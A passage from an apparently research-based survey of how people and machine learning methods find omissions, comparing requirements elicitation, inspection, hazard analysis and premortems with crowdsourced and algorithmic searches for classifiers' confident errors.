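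Headings should help with narrow thinking, and encouragement should help with shallow thinking. The dissertation experiment gave students headings and a second attempt at listing their objectives. Their first lists covered 9.6 of the objectives they later ticked, and their additions covered another 2.9, a gain of 30%. They still left out about nine of the 22 objectives they ticked.

To separate the effect of the headings from that of a second attempt, the researchers had 158 business students list what they wanted from a school only once. Some got a blank page, some got headings such as "professional benefits" and "personal costs", and some got four sample objectives. The students with headings wrote longer lists than those with a blank page (12.7 entries against 9.2), but both groups omitted an average of 7.9 objectives that they later ticked. The extra entries seem mostly to have described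 in more detail goals the students would have covered anyway.

Seeing the sample objectives made students omit more objectives, 10.8 on average. All four samples were about a school's reputation, ranking or teaching quality. Psychologists have found that showing people part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, and this may have happened here.

In the largest experiment, which tested encouragement, 295 business students listed their objectives for an internship, 6.4 on average. Each student then received one of six prompts to add more. Five of the prompts opened with a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, and that most can add more without much extra effort.

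| Prompt | Objectives added (average) | Share of people who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list, no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, add any more, with four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning made the biggest difference. Without it, most people looked over their lists and added nothing. When people got the warning and a target of nine, they added about three-quarters as many objectives as they had started with. Headings led people to add slightly more objectives than the warning alone did, but the difference could be due to chance.

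These gains measure the number of entries, and the business school experiment showed that a longer list isn't always more complete. Participants rated the added objectives as highly as the original ones, but the warning had told them that forgotten objectives are just as important, which may have influenced their ratings. The doctoral students, who received no such warning, also rated their additions highly. Bond and colleagues advise people to write a list alone, try to double it, and only then look at a ready-made one.

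### Why a tidy list hides its own gaps

People who read someone else's list have a similar problem. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978, which used a fault tree for a car that won't start. The tree had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, mischief and "all other problems". Students estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. The 93 who saw the whole tree put 7.8% under "all other problems".

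A second group of 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three, so anyone who noticed the gap should have put about 47% under "all other problems". The second group put 14% there. They gave most of the missing share to the branches they could see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Another 26 students saw a tree with no battery, fuel or engine branch. They put 23% under "all other problems" when they should have put 61%, even though the first group had considered the battery the most common cause.

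The researchers had told everyone in the instructions that the branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. A warning worked much better for Bond and colleagues, perhaps because they said how much people usually forget and then asked for new entries. The students with the fault tree only had to write a number beside "all other problems", which they could do without thinking of any.

Slovic and colleagues also tested professional car mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, and judged them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh. Mechanics who saw the whole tree put 6% under "all other problems", and those who saw it without starting, ignition and mischief put 21.5%. The right figure for the second group was 44%, so they made about 41% of the necessary correction, compared with 16% for students with the same tree. Only 29 mechanics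 took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully for what was missing.

The effect has at least three possible explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, think of them but file them under a branch they can see, or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested all three and found that failing to think of the causes mattered most. Misfiling also contributed, but trust in the tree did not.

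This explains why a neat arrangement can mislead. The heading "battery" reminds a reader of corroded terminals and lights left on overnight, while "all other problems" brings nothing in particular to mind. Similarly, someone who reviews a specification section by section will mostly think of things that belong in the existing sections, rather than in a section nobody wrote. An external reference can supply the reminders they lack.

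### Criteria that people form while judging results

Reminders can only bring back goals that people already have. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professional developers set up automatic checks on a language model's output. The model had to pick out named entities, such as Nike, from tweets. The developers' tool suggested criteria for a good answer and wrote code or prompts to test for them. The developers also graded a sample of answers as good or bad, so the tool could choose the tests that best matched their grades.

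The developers needed criteria to grade the answers, but they worked out many of them while grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two developers at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

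Hashtags caused similar trouble. All the developers had a criterion against them, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer wanted the model to leave out the company altogether and another wanted it to report "Nike" without the symbol. A third was unsure what to allow and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Eight developers were pleased with how well the tool's suggestions matched what they wanted, including all five whose criteria drifted. Their approval, though sincere, was poor evidence that the list of criteria was complete.

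Not every change of this kind uncovers a missing requirement. A developer who relaxes a rule from "all" to "most" may have realized that the rule was too strict, or may be settling for what the model can do. Grades are also an imperfect guide, since one developer twice marked an answer as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria would keep changing however long people spent grading, because the changes depend on what the model produces. They compare this to the law, where new cases keep raising unsettled questions. This is plausible, but the study can't establish it because it followed only nine people working on one task for a short time.

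Still, an interviewer could not have learned these developers' views on "#Nike" by asking for their criteria before they had seen any answers, because they had not formed those views yet. To find criteria like that, people need something to judge, such as a prototype or a batch of sample outputs. Both developers who graded some answers before choosing their criteria found it very useful. Another developer, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before they start.

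## Which elicitation and review techniques find omissions?

Which omissions a technique finds depends on what it compares the specification against. Interviews can bring out what users know, and reviewers can use a checklist to look for past mistakes, but neither helps with a danger that the users have never met and the checklist leaves out. Most of the controlled experiments concern interviews and inspections. Even for these techniques, researchers usually counted the requirements or faults that people found and could seldom measure how much was still missing.

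### Interviews and prompts

An analyst, the person who gathers requirements for a new system, usually starts by interviewing the people who will use it. The analyst makes up questions along the way in an unstructured interview and follows a prepared list in a structured one. In both, the external reference is what the interviewee knows and can recall.

In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, in which people arrange cards into groups, and thinking aloud during a task tended to do worse. Davis and colleagues call their findings preliminary because hardly anyone had repeated the experiments.

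The evidence is thin relative to the number of elicitation techniques and measures of success. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011) found 30 usable studies, which covered 43 techniques and 50 measures. The studies supplied 100 results for 2,150 possible combinations of technique and measure. They differed too much for a meta-analysis, so the reviewers checked whether similar studies agreed. An update, *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Dieste, Lopez and Ramos), added 13 studies, and its results again favoured interviews in most situations. The new data also strengthened the evidence that laddering, in which the analyst builds a hierarchy out of the user's answers, gathers fuller information than sorting, but overturned an earlier conclusion that laddering and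 unstructured interviews take equally long.

Some of this research has little to do with software. *In Search of Requirements Analyst Characteristics that Influence Requirements Elicitation Effectiveness*, by Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, describes two experiments on how well various techniques drew out what geology students knew about igneous rocks and what medical students knew about abdominal complaints. The students already had this knowledge, but people describing a system that doesn't exist yet have to imagine using it, which may be harder.

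The wording of the questions makes a large difference. *Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination* (Rogich and Browne, 1998) reports an experiment in which 45 adults who had worked with databases said what an online grocery shop would need. Such shops were rare at the time, so few participants would have thought about this before. An interviewer who didn't know the hypotheses asked 15 of them questions beginning with "who", "what", "when", "where", "how" and "why". Another 15 got questions based on a theory of how people organize knowledge. The other 15 got Rogich and Browne's own prompts. Some of these were about goals, processes, tasks and data, and others were meant to counter overconfidence and the tendency to mention only what comes to mind easily.

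| Questions | Requirements (average) | General topics | Detailed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who, what, when, where, how, why | 30.8 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| From a theory of knowledge | 40.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| Rogich and Browne's prompts | 66.3 | 9.1 | 19.3 |

With the new prompts, people named more than twice as many requirements as with the "who, what" questions and covered six times as many detailed topics. The number of general topics they covered also rose slightly, but that difference could be due to chance. The prompts evidently helped people think in more depth, but there is little sign that they helped people consider a wider range of topics. An analyst who uses them may learn a lot about delivery and payment but still miss a topic the customer never thought of.

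Rogich and Browne conclude that analysts need only one set of questions, because the order of categories from most to least mentioned was similar in all three groups (the rank correlations were 0.77 and 0.79). This doesn't follow, because two people can both talk mainly about delivery and name quite different requirements for it. The study also had no master list like the one Bond and colleagues used, so we don't know how many requirements each group left out. *An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation* (Browne and Rogich, 2001) gives the same main result, probably from the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as a replication. A later experiment did repeat the comparison with "who, what" questions, and the new prompts again produced more requirements, mainly about the information a system would need.

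### When analysts stop asking

An interview can also miss things because the analyst ends it too soon. Pitts and Browne (1998), in *Investigating Evaluative Stopping Rules in Information Requirements Determination*, describe four rules that people may use to decide they have heard enough:

- They feel that the information as a whole is sufficient.
- The latest answer added very little.
- Every item on a mental list has an answer.
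- Their picture of the problem has stopped changing.

All of these depend on what the analyst has thought to ask. If refunds aren't on the mental list, the analyst can complete the list and form a stable picture of the shop without asking about them.

Pitts and Browne (2004), in *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation*, identified the stopping rules 54 practising analysts had used and found that some led to more requirements, and more complete ones. Experience affected which rule the analysts used, but according to Aranda and colleagues it had no effect on how many requirements they obtained or how broad and detailed these were. In two other experiments, experienced interviewers did 3% and 17% better than novices, but both differences could be due to chance. In Aranda and colleagues' own study, experience was a slight disadvantage, but the study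 had usable interview data from only ten people. In a later experiment covering four subject areas, training and interviewing experience did help. Results also depended heavily on who was being interviewed, which is a good reason to talk to several people, as Keeney did at Seagate.

Pitts and Browne also tested whether prompts could help. Once the analysts thought they had finished, some went over the task again with "who, what" questions. Others got prompts to build scenarios, ask for examples, look for causes and think of counterarguments. The same person played the customer for every analyst and read prepared answers from cards, so a better result could not come from a more talkative customer. The full results, published in 2007, favoured the second group's prompts. Asking for a counterargument ("why would a customer give up halfway through an order?") can lead an analyst to a requirement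 that none of the four stopping rules would have revealed.

### Inspecting the document

In an inspection, several reviewers read a specification separately, write down its faults and then meet to combine their lists. They may read without guidance, which researchers call ad hoc inspection, or use a checklist of questions that past inspections have shown to be useful. One such question is what happens if input arrives faster than the system can process it. In a third method, each reviewer follows a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, and different reviewers get different scenarios.

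Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, compared these methods with 48 graduate students and later with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams of three inspected specifications for a car's cruise control and for a system that monitors water levels in a steam generator. The documents were 31 and 24 pages long, mostly in formal notation. The researchers knew of 26 naturally occurring faults in one and 42 in the other, and measured the share that each reviewer and each team found.

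Both students and professionals detected more faults when they reviewed with scenarios than with checklists or no guidance. In the original study of students, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) reported an improvement of roughly 35%. Reviewers using scenarios found more of the kinds of faults that the scenarios targeted and did no worse on the rest. Checklists were no better than reading without guidance. Team meetings didn't help either, because the faults first noticed there were offset by faults that individuals had noticed beforehand but failed to report.

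Porter and Votta blame the checklists' general wording. A question such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" gives a reviewer no method for answering it. The reviewers also all had the same checklist, so they could easily have duplicated each other's work and missed the same things.

The advantage of scenarios may be less general than it looks. Teams that used them in the first round had to use them again in the second, because people who have learned a systematic method can't easily go back to reading without one. Porter and Votta acknowledge that they therefore can't rule out that the teams that used only scenarios were better to begin with. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) independently repeated the experiment and found that reviewers did no better with scenarios. Like the original, it found no benefit from meetings.

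The experiments also provide limited evidence about omissions, because the detection rates cover every kind of fault and only one of the three scenarios dealt with missing functions, which it combined with ambiguities. The researchers had also compiled the list of known faults themselves from the documents. If a specification had lacked something that only a steam engineer would know, that omission would probably have been missing from the list too, and no reviewer could have got credit for finding it. The results are therefore better evidence about gaps that a careful reader can infer from the text than about external completeness.

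Walia and Carver (2009) note in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors* that inspectors still miss faults when they use techniques of this kind. They recommend looking for the misunderstanding behind a group of related faults, then using it to search for more. For example, inspectors who find two requirements that don't cover a faulty sensor might conclude that the writer assumed sensors always work, and reread every other requirement that depends on one. The drawback is that this depends on how well the inspectors can guess what the writer was thinking.

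### Checking against a domain model

A domain model is often a diagram in which boxes stand for things in the field, such as an administrator or a simulation, and lines stand for relations between them, such as "modifies". The reviewer checks that each thing appears in at least one requirement, and that any two things connected by a line appear together in at least one. If either check fails, something may be missing.

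The requirements for an aerospace simulator show how this works and when it fails. In the model, other programs could reach a simulation through a web service or through FTP, a standard way of transferring files. Only one requirement mentioned FTP. If the writer had left it out, the FTP box would have had no match, and a reviewer could have spotted the gap. But two requirements mentioned "web service". If the writer had left it out of one, the box would still have matched the other, and the reviewer would have seen no sign of the omission in the model.

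Researchers tested how often a model would reveal a gap by deleting requirements from three industrial projects: the simulator, a sensor platform and a content management system. They picked 35 requirements at random from each project. Eight experts, two or three to a project, drew models of the concepts involved without being told which requirements had been picked. A program then deleted requirements at random, in increasing numbers, and counted the model elements that no longer had a match in the remaining requirements. It repeated this 100 times.

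| Project | Average mentions of each concept | Model elements left without a match after 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace simulator | 1.5 | 23.4% |
| Sensor platform | 1.7 | 22.7% |
| Content management system | 7.4 | 15.3% |

Deleting ten requirements, or 29% of each sample, left somewhat less than 29% of the model without a match. This unmatched share rose almost linearly as the program deleted more requirements. It rose more slowly for the content management system, probably because its requirements often repeated the same concepts.

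Missing details were much harder to detect. In the simulator project, deleting five whole requirements left 12.5% of the model unmatched. Deleting five conditions, such as "while a simulation is under execution", left only 1.5% unmatched, and deleting five constraints left 2.3%. Across the three projects, the model was on average 4.4 times as sensitive to a missing requirement as to a missing detail. The sentence missing from Mars Polar Lander's software specification would have been hard to detect, because the other clauses mentioned the sensors.

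These percentages measure whether the model contained information that could reveal a gap. They don't measure recall, because nobody in the experiment tried to find the gaps. A real reviewer might tire before reaching the unmatched box, or see it and not realize that something was missing. Reviewers would also encounter many false alarms, because writers leave some things out deliberately. For example, the simulator's model had a box for "user", while the requirements mentioned only particular kinds of user, such as administrators. The study didn't measure how much time reviewers would waste on false alarms.

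The test was also favourable because the experts had built each model around terms from the complete requirements, and at least one expert on each project had helped write those requirements. In ordinary work, someone who forgets a requirement may well leave the same concept out of the model, so comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

A model that somebody else has drawn is less likely to share the writer's blind spots. *Usefulness of open domain model for identifying missing software requirements concepts* (2024) describes a method that uses models already available online. It recommends concepts that may be missing, based on where the elements that match the requirements lie in the model. The recommendations improved by 146% in one field and 223% in another. But a large relative gain can start from a very low base, so these figures don't show how many of the recommendations would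 be worth reading.

### Hazard analysis with guide words

People find some omissions only when they ask how a system could cause harm. In Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow in each of four situations described by a fixed set of guide words.

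Mars Polar Lander's command to shut down its descent engines makes a convenient example.

| Guide words | What could go wrong | Requirement this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The lander is on the ground but the engines keep firing, and it tips over | Shut the engines down once a leg is on the ground |
| Provided when it causes a hazard | The lander is still in the air, and it falls | Never shut the engines down before a leg is on the ground |
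| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The command comes more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown, and the lander tips over | Shut the engines down within 50 milliseconds of touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | This doesn't apply to a single command, but it does apply to the braking thrust, which could end too soon | Keep braking until a leg is on the ground |

The analysts then look for ways each of these could happen. For a mid-air shutdown, they would ask what could make the software treat the lander as having landed. The feedback might be false or out of date. Both possibilities are directly relevant to the lander's fault, in which a false reading stayed in memory.

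However, it is easy to get the right answer from a method when we already know the answer. The analysts would still have needed someone who knew about the leg test. JPL's experts had thought of a premature touchdown signal without STPA, but then let a description of the software reassure them. Nobody can know whether STPA would have made them more persistent, though it might have, since analysts using it look for ways a program could do harm while working exactly as written.

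Older methods include fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts go through the parts of a system and work out what happens if each one breaks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply both methods and STPA to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found more of the software's safety requirements with STPA, but needed more time. Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and got broadly similar results from both. Students are not safety engineers, and a comparison on one system can easily depend on who did each analysis. STPA may well find more omissions in software, but the published comparisons don't establish how many more.

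### The premortem

In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has already failed. Each person works alone to list reasons for the failure, so that nobody has to be the only critic, and then the team discusses the lists. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the technique to make doubts easier to voice. It needs no diagram or special training, but it brings in no new information, so it can reveal only what the participants already know or can imagine.

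The scientific evidence usually cited for premortems is an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) in which people explained events. Participants gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, for an event they were told was certain than for one that might or might not happen. Placing the event in the past made little difference by itself. If this carries over to plans, the important part of a premortem is the instruction to treat the failure as a fact.

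The experiment counted and classified people's explanations for hypothetical events, so there were no correct reasons to compare the answers with. It therefore can't support the claim, often made in popular accounts, that the exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. A team that holds a premortem will probably list more possible failures, but we don't know how many of the additions would be real omissions, or how many real omissions the team would still miss.

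### Learning from anomalies and near misses

Engineers can also find omissions by studying what happens when a system is tested and used. Lutz and Mikulski counted the missing requirements in their spacecraft reports and also used the reports to advise engineers on finding more. They consider reports from testing and operations a rich but little-used source of requirements.

Useful information is most easily lost from reports that turn out to be false alarms. Engineers changed nothing in response to 64 of the reports from testing the Mars rovers. This was usually reasonable, for example when a newer version of the software had already removed the problem. But in 26 of the 64, Lutz and Mikulski thought the same misunderstanding could happen again in flight. One tester had sent commands to a device that was switched off and expected it to reject them, but it carried them out when it next started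 up. The software was working as specified, but an operator who made the same assumption during the mission could have caused serious trouble.

Another tester had reset a counter and found that the reading didn't change. The reading showed the highest value the counter had ever reached, which the software needed to protect the spacecraft against faults. Here the sound requirement lacked an explanation. Lutz and Mikulski advise improving the documentation or training in such cases, since behaviour that surprises a tester will probably surprise a user. They also suggest adding recurring misunderstandings to inspection checklists and test cases. That would give reviewers more specific questions than the checklists in Porter and Votta's experiment did.

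When engineers find a missing requirement, they have to decide whether to put it in the software or in an operating procedure. A new procedure is cheaper and less risky than changing software on a spacecraft in flight. For example, after two simultaneous streams of data caused a problem, one team told operators to send only one at a time. But several of the critical anomalies happened because people didn't follow a procedure, and the people who know the reason for a rule may leave during a mission that lasts many years. Lutz and Mikulski therefore prefer to put new requirements in the software when a mistake would have severe consequences.

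They also recommend sharing what one project learns with similar projects. In four of the flight reports, the operators decided their own spacecraft needed no correction but warned that the same misunderstanding could occur on a later one.

This approach can find things that nobody would have thought of in an interview, such as debris that blinds a spacecraft, but only after something has gone wrong, or at least looked wrong. Lutz and Mikulski show that the reports contained evidence of missing requirements, but they didn't test whether projects that search their reports have fewer failures afterwards.

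### The techniques compared

| Technique | External reference | Omissions it can reach | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews and prompts | What users know and can recall | Unstated requirements, especially details of familiar topics | Several controlled experiments, few of them replicated; most count requirements without measuring what is missing |
| Inspection with a checklist | Past mistakes | Gaps that resemble earlier ones | Controlled experiments found no advantage over reading without guidance |
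| Inspection with assigned scenarios | A procedure for each class of fault | Missing functions that a reader can infer from the text | Better in experiments with students and professionals, but an independent replication found no advantage |
| Domain model | Experts' map of the field | Whole requirements about concepts in the model; details much less often | Deletion test on three industrial projects; no test of whether people notice the gaps |
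| STPA | Diagram of control and feedback, with guide words | Safety requirements and false assumptions about feedback | A small student experiment favours it; a case study found results similar to FMEA's |
| Premortem | None beyond the participants' knowledge and imagination | Risks that people know about but haven't mentioned | Indirect: an experiment on explaining events, with no measure of correctness |
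| Mining anomaly reports | Records of surprises in testing and use | Domain assumptions and rare events that nobody foresaw | Analysis of reports from eight spacecraft projects; no comparison with projects that didn't do it |

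## How does machine learning research look for unknown unknowns?

In machine learning, unknown unknowns are a model's confident errors. Researchers look for them by paying people to find them, using algorithms to choose which of the model's answers to check, and having language models write tests. People can usually check a suspected error by finding the right answer, but they can't look up a forgotten requirement, so only some of these methods carry over to specifications.

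### Why confidence scores miss these errors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each answer. Errors with low scores are known unknowns, because people can tell from the score that the answer may be wrong. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a system that sends a photo to a person for checking only when it has low confidence about whether the photo shows a cat. Active learning is a family of techniques for choosing which examples people should label. Most of these techniques pick the cases where the model is least certain, so they tend to miss confident errors.

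*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes how a confident error can arise. Suppose the training photos show black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two, so a model may learn to rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It will then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The confidence score doesn't reveal the error because it comes from the same faulty rule as the label.

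### Paying people to find mistakes

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) concerns a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than 0.1% of pages contain hate speech. If the classifier is right about 95% of pages of each kind, someone checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it labeled harmless. They will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it labeled hateful.

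The researchers turned the search into a game. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, submitted pages that they expected the classifier to get wrong. They earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error that trusted judges confirmed.

The first version worked badly because players waited between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had won. When the researchers showed them the classifier's output immediately, players went for the easiest errors, which were harmless pages that it labeled hateful. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming the classifier was wrong. The researchers then split the game into two tasks, one for harmless pages labeled hateful and one for hateful pages labeled harmless, and made the bonus grow with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

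They compared this last version with the usual check, in which people inspect a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. For hate speech, 27% of the pages players submitted were errors, compared with 9% of the pages in the sample. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. A quarter of the errors players found were pages the classifier had labelled harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the sample were pages it had narrowly misclassified.

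These percentages slightly overstate the game's advantage. Players saw the classifier's verdict before they submitted a page, so they could discard pages it got right, and the comparison leaves out the time they spent searching. Better evidence for the game is that the pages players found had a pattern. A new model trained only on those pages learned to tell the hateful ones from the harmless ones fairly well, which would be unlikely if they were unrelated oddities. The model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of mistake.

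Others have since used the same idea on a larger scale. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes CATS4ML, a public contest in 2020 that rewarded people for finding images that leading classifiers got wrong.

### Choosing which answers to check

In Lakkaraju's method, the user picks a category in which mistakes are serious, such as "cat" in the example above, and collects every input that the model has confidently placed there. An oracle (anyone or anything that knows the right answer, usually a person) can then label a limited number of them. The method works without access to the model's workings or its training data.

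An algorithm first divides the inputs into groups, each with a short description based on features, such as reviews that contain one word and lack another. It gives priority to descriptions that group inputs with similar features and similar confidence scores, and adds groups until every input belongs to one. The model probably handles similar inputs similarly, so if it is confident but wrong about one input, it may also be wrong about others like it.

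The algorithm then has to decide which group to sample next. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with a limited number of plays has to divide them between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. The algorithm samples each group once, and after that it always picks the group with the highest score. In simplified form, the score is:

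share of checked inputs that were errors + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of checks so far and n is the number of checks in that group. The second term is large for groups with few checks, so a group whose first checks find few errors is still checked again. The full version also subtracts the cost of each check and gives less weight to a group's older results as fewer unchecked items remain, since each error found leaves one fewer to find.

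Suppose the model from the earlier example has confidently labelled 64 photos "cat", and the algorithm has sorted them into 4 small white animals, 30 other white animals and 30 brown animals. Nobody knows yet that the small white animals are all chihuahuas, the other white ones are all cats, and half of the brown ones are dogs. The user can check only ten photos.

| Check | Score, small white | Score, other white | Score, brown | Group sampled | Right label |
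|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | Small white | Dog |
| 2 | – | – | – | Other white | Cat |
| 3 | – | – | – | Brown | Dog |
| 4 | 2.48 | 1.48 | 2.48 | Small white (tie) | Dog |
| 5 | 2.18 | 1.67 | 2.67 | Brown | Cat |
| 6 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.77 | Small white | Dog |
| 7 | 2.09 | 1.89 | 1.84 | Small white | Dog |
| 8 | None left | 1.97 | 1.89 | Other white | Cat |
| 9 | None left | 1.44 | 1.94 | Brown | Dog |
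| 10 | None left | 1.48 | 1.88 | Brown | Dog |

The ten checks find seven dogs, while ten random checks would find three on average. The algorithm checks all the chihuahuas, returns to the white cats because one check there was little evidence, and then concentrates on the brown animals. Reducing the weight of older results would only swap the eighth and ninth checks. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' own test on photos, the algorithm also checked every photo in a small group of white chihuahuas early on and sampled brown dogs more often than white cats.

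That test used 25,000 photos of cats and dogs, and others used film reviews and Amazon reviews. The budget was enough to check 20% of the confident answers. On the photos, the method did better than checking answers at random, checking the least confident ones, or checking the photos least like the training data, even though this last approach needs access to that data.

However, the test conditions favoured the method. In three of the four datasets, the researchers had removed certain kinds of example from the training data, which makes clustered errors likely. They also counted any score above 0.65 as confident, which is a low threshold. The method depends on errors forming clusters that the available features can describe. The researchers acknowledge that without such features, no algorithm could do better than a blind search.

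### Rewarding variety

In the worked example, two chihuahuas are enough to suggest that the model mistakes chihuahuas for cats, but the algorithm uses two more checks to confirm it. Bansal and Weld (2018) object in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* that Lakkaraju's reward is the same for a near-duplicate as for a new kind of error, so it doesn't reward finding out how far a blind spot extends. The reward is also as high for an error on a highly unusual input as for one in a region where many inputs fall. When Bansal and Weld trained a model on photos without black cats, most of the first five errors that the best bandit strategy found were similar-looking tabbies near a cage.

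Their remedy is to reward coverage. The value of a set of discovered errors, S, is:

U(S) = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, s)

The sum runs over every input x in the test set. The model's confidence in its answer is c(x), and max sim(x, s) is the similarity between x and the most similar error in S. A second chihuahua adds little value because the first is already similar to the other chihuahuas, but the first brown dog adds a lot.

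An algorithm that knew where all the errors were and always took the most valuable one next would come within a constant factor of the best possible result. A real algorithm has to estimate each input's chance of being an error, and it updates the estimate after each check. Bansal and Weld's version scored between 24% and 46% higher than the bandit on four datasets, and averaged 61% of the score of an algorithm that knew all the errors. But the score measured coverage, which the bandit wasn't designed to maximize, so the result mainly shows that finding many errors and finding varied errors are different goals.

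Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, combined a bandit algorithm with people's ability to write counterexamples. They summarized a model's confident behaviour in simple rules, for example that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad". A worker saw a review that fitted the rule and that the model had confidently called positive. If the review was actually negative, the worker reported the error. Otherwise, the worker rewrote it to be negative while still fitting the rule. The new review could say, for example, "Even the best scenes are dull".

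This raised the total value of the finds, after costs, by 32% to 69% over Lakkaraju's algorithm on three datasets. A bandit algorithm chose which rule to show next, but choosing rules at random worked about as well. Showing workers a rule helped a lot on two datasets and little on the third, where the rules described the model poorly. Much of the benefit probably came from letting workers write new examples, since an algorithm that samples a fixed set cannot find errors outside it.

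### When the data hide a whole category

An oracle can't help if it lacks the same information as the model. In *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020) imagine community health centres that can't afford a CT scanner. Their doctors attribute coughing and breathlessness to asthma or pneumonia, so lung cancer never appears in the records, and a model trained on those records can't diagnose it. Asking the doctors to check the model's answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would make the same mistake. Mars Polar Lander's programmers were in a similar position, because they had never heard of the false touchdown signal.

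The remedy is to collect a new kind of data. Zhang and colleagues first train a model that can withhold an answer when its confidence is low. If it withholds too many answers, even after training on plenty of data, they suspect a hidden category. They then take a list of further measurements that might help, collect each one for a sample of cases, drop the less useful half of the list, and repeat until one measurement is left. After retraining the model with that measurement, they treat the cases where its confidence is still low as candidates for the new category.

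One test used images of handwritten digits, which researchers had described by six sets of features. The method raised accuracy from 57% to 87% when it started with the least informative set and the budget covered 30% of the possible measurements. It did not help when it started with the most informative set, where accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 93.4% for ordinary training.

This is the closest parallel in machine learning to a missing requirement, because the category itself is absent. But the method treats confident answers as safe, so it would miss the errors that Lakkaraju's algorithm looks for. Someone also has to think to put the CT scan on the list.

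### Explaining groups of errors

A model's errors are of limited use until someone can say what they have in common. Slice discovery algorithms sort the errors into groups, and a person then describes each group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether those descriptions are right in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photos in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups came from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of errors. The students wrote 180 descriptions, including "broccoli on pizza".

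The researchers found enough matching photos to check 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photos of the object in general. Of the descriptions from Domino's groups, 73% were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from the random samples. Only the difference between Domino and the random samples was statistically significant.

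Descriptions that fitted most of a group were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two algorithms. This makes sense because an algorithm that looks for errors may pick out the photos of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out those it got right. Three students saw each group, and for 75% of the groups they did not all describe the same thing.

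Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, used known errors to look for ones nobody had seen. People, or the language model GPT-3.5, explained a model's confident error, suggested a different cause that might produce others, and wrote new training examples based on both ideas. Retraining smaller models on GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 22%, compared with 16% for the people's examples, which cost more than ten times as much. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the second, more speculative cause.

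### Language models as auditors

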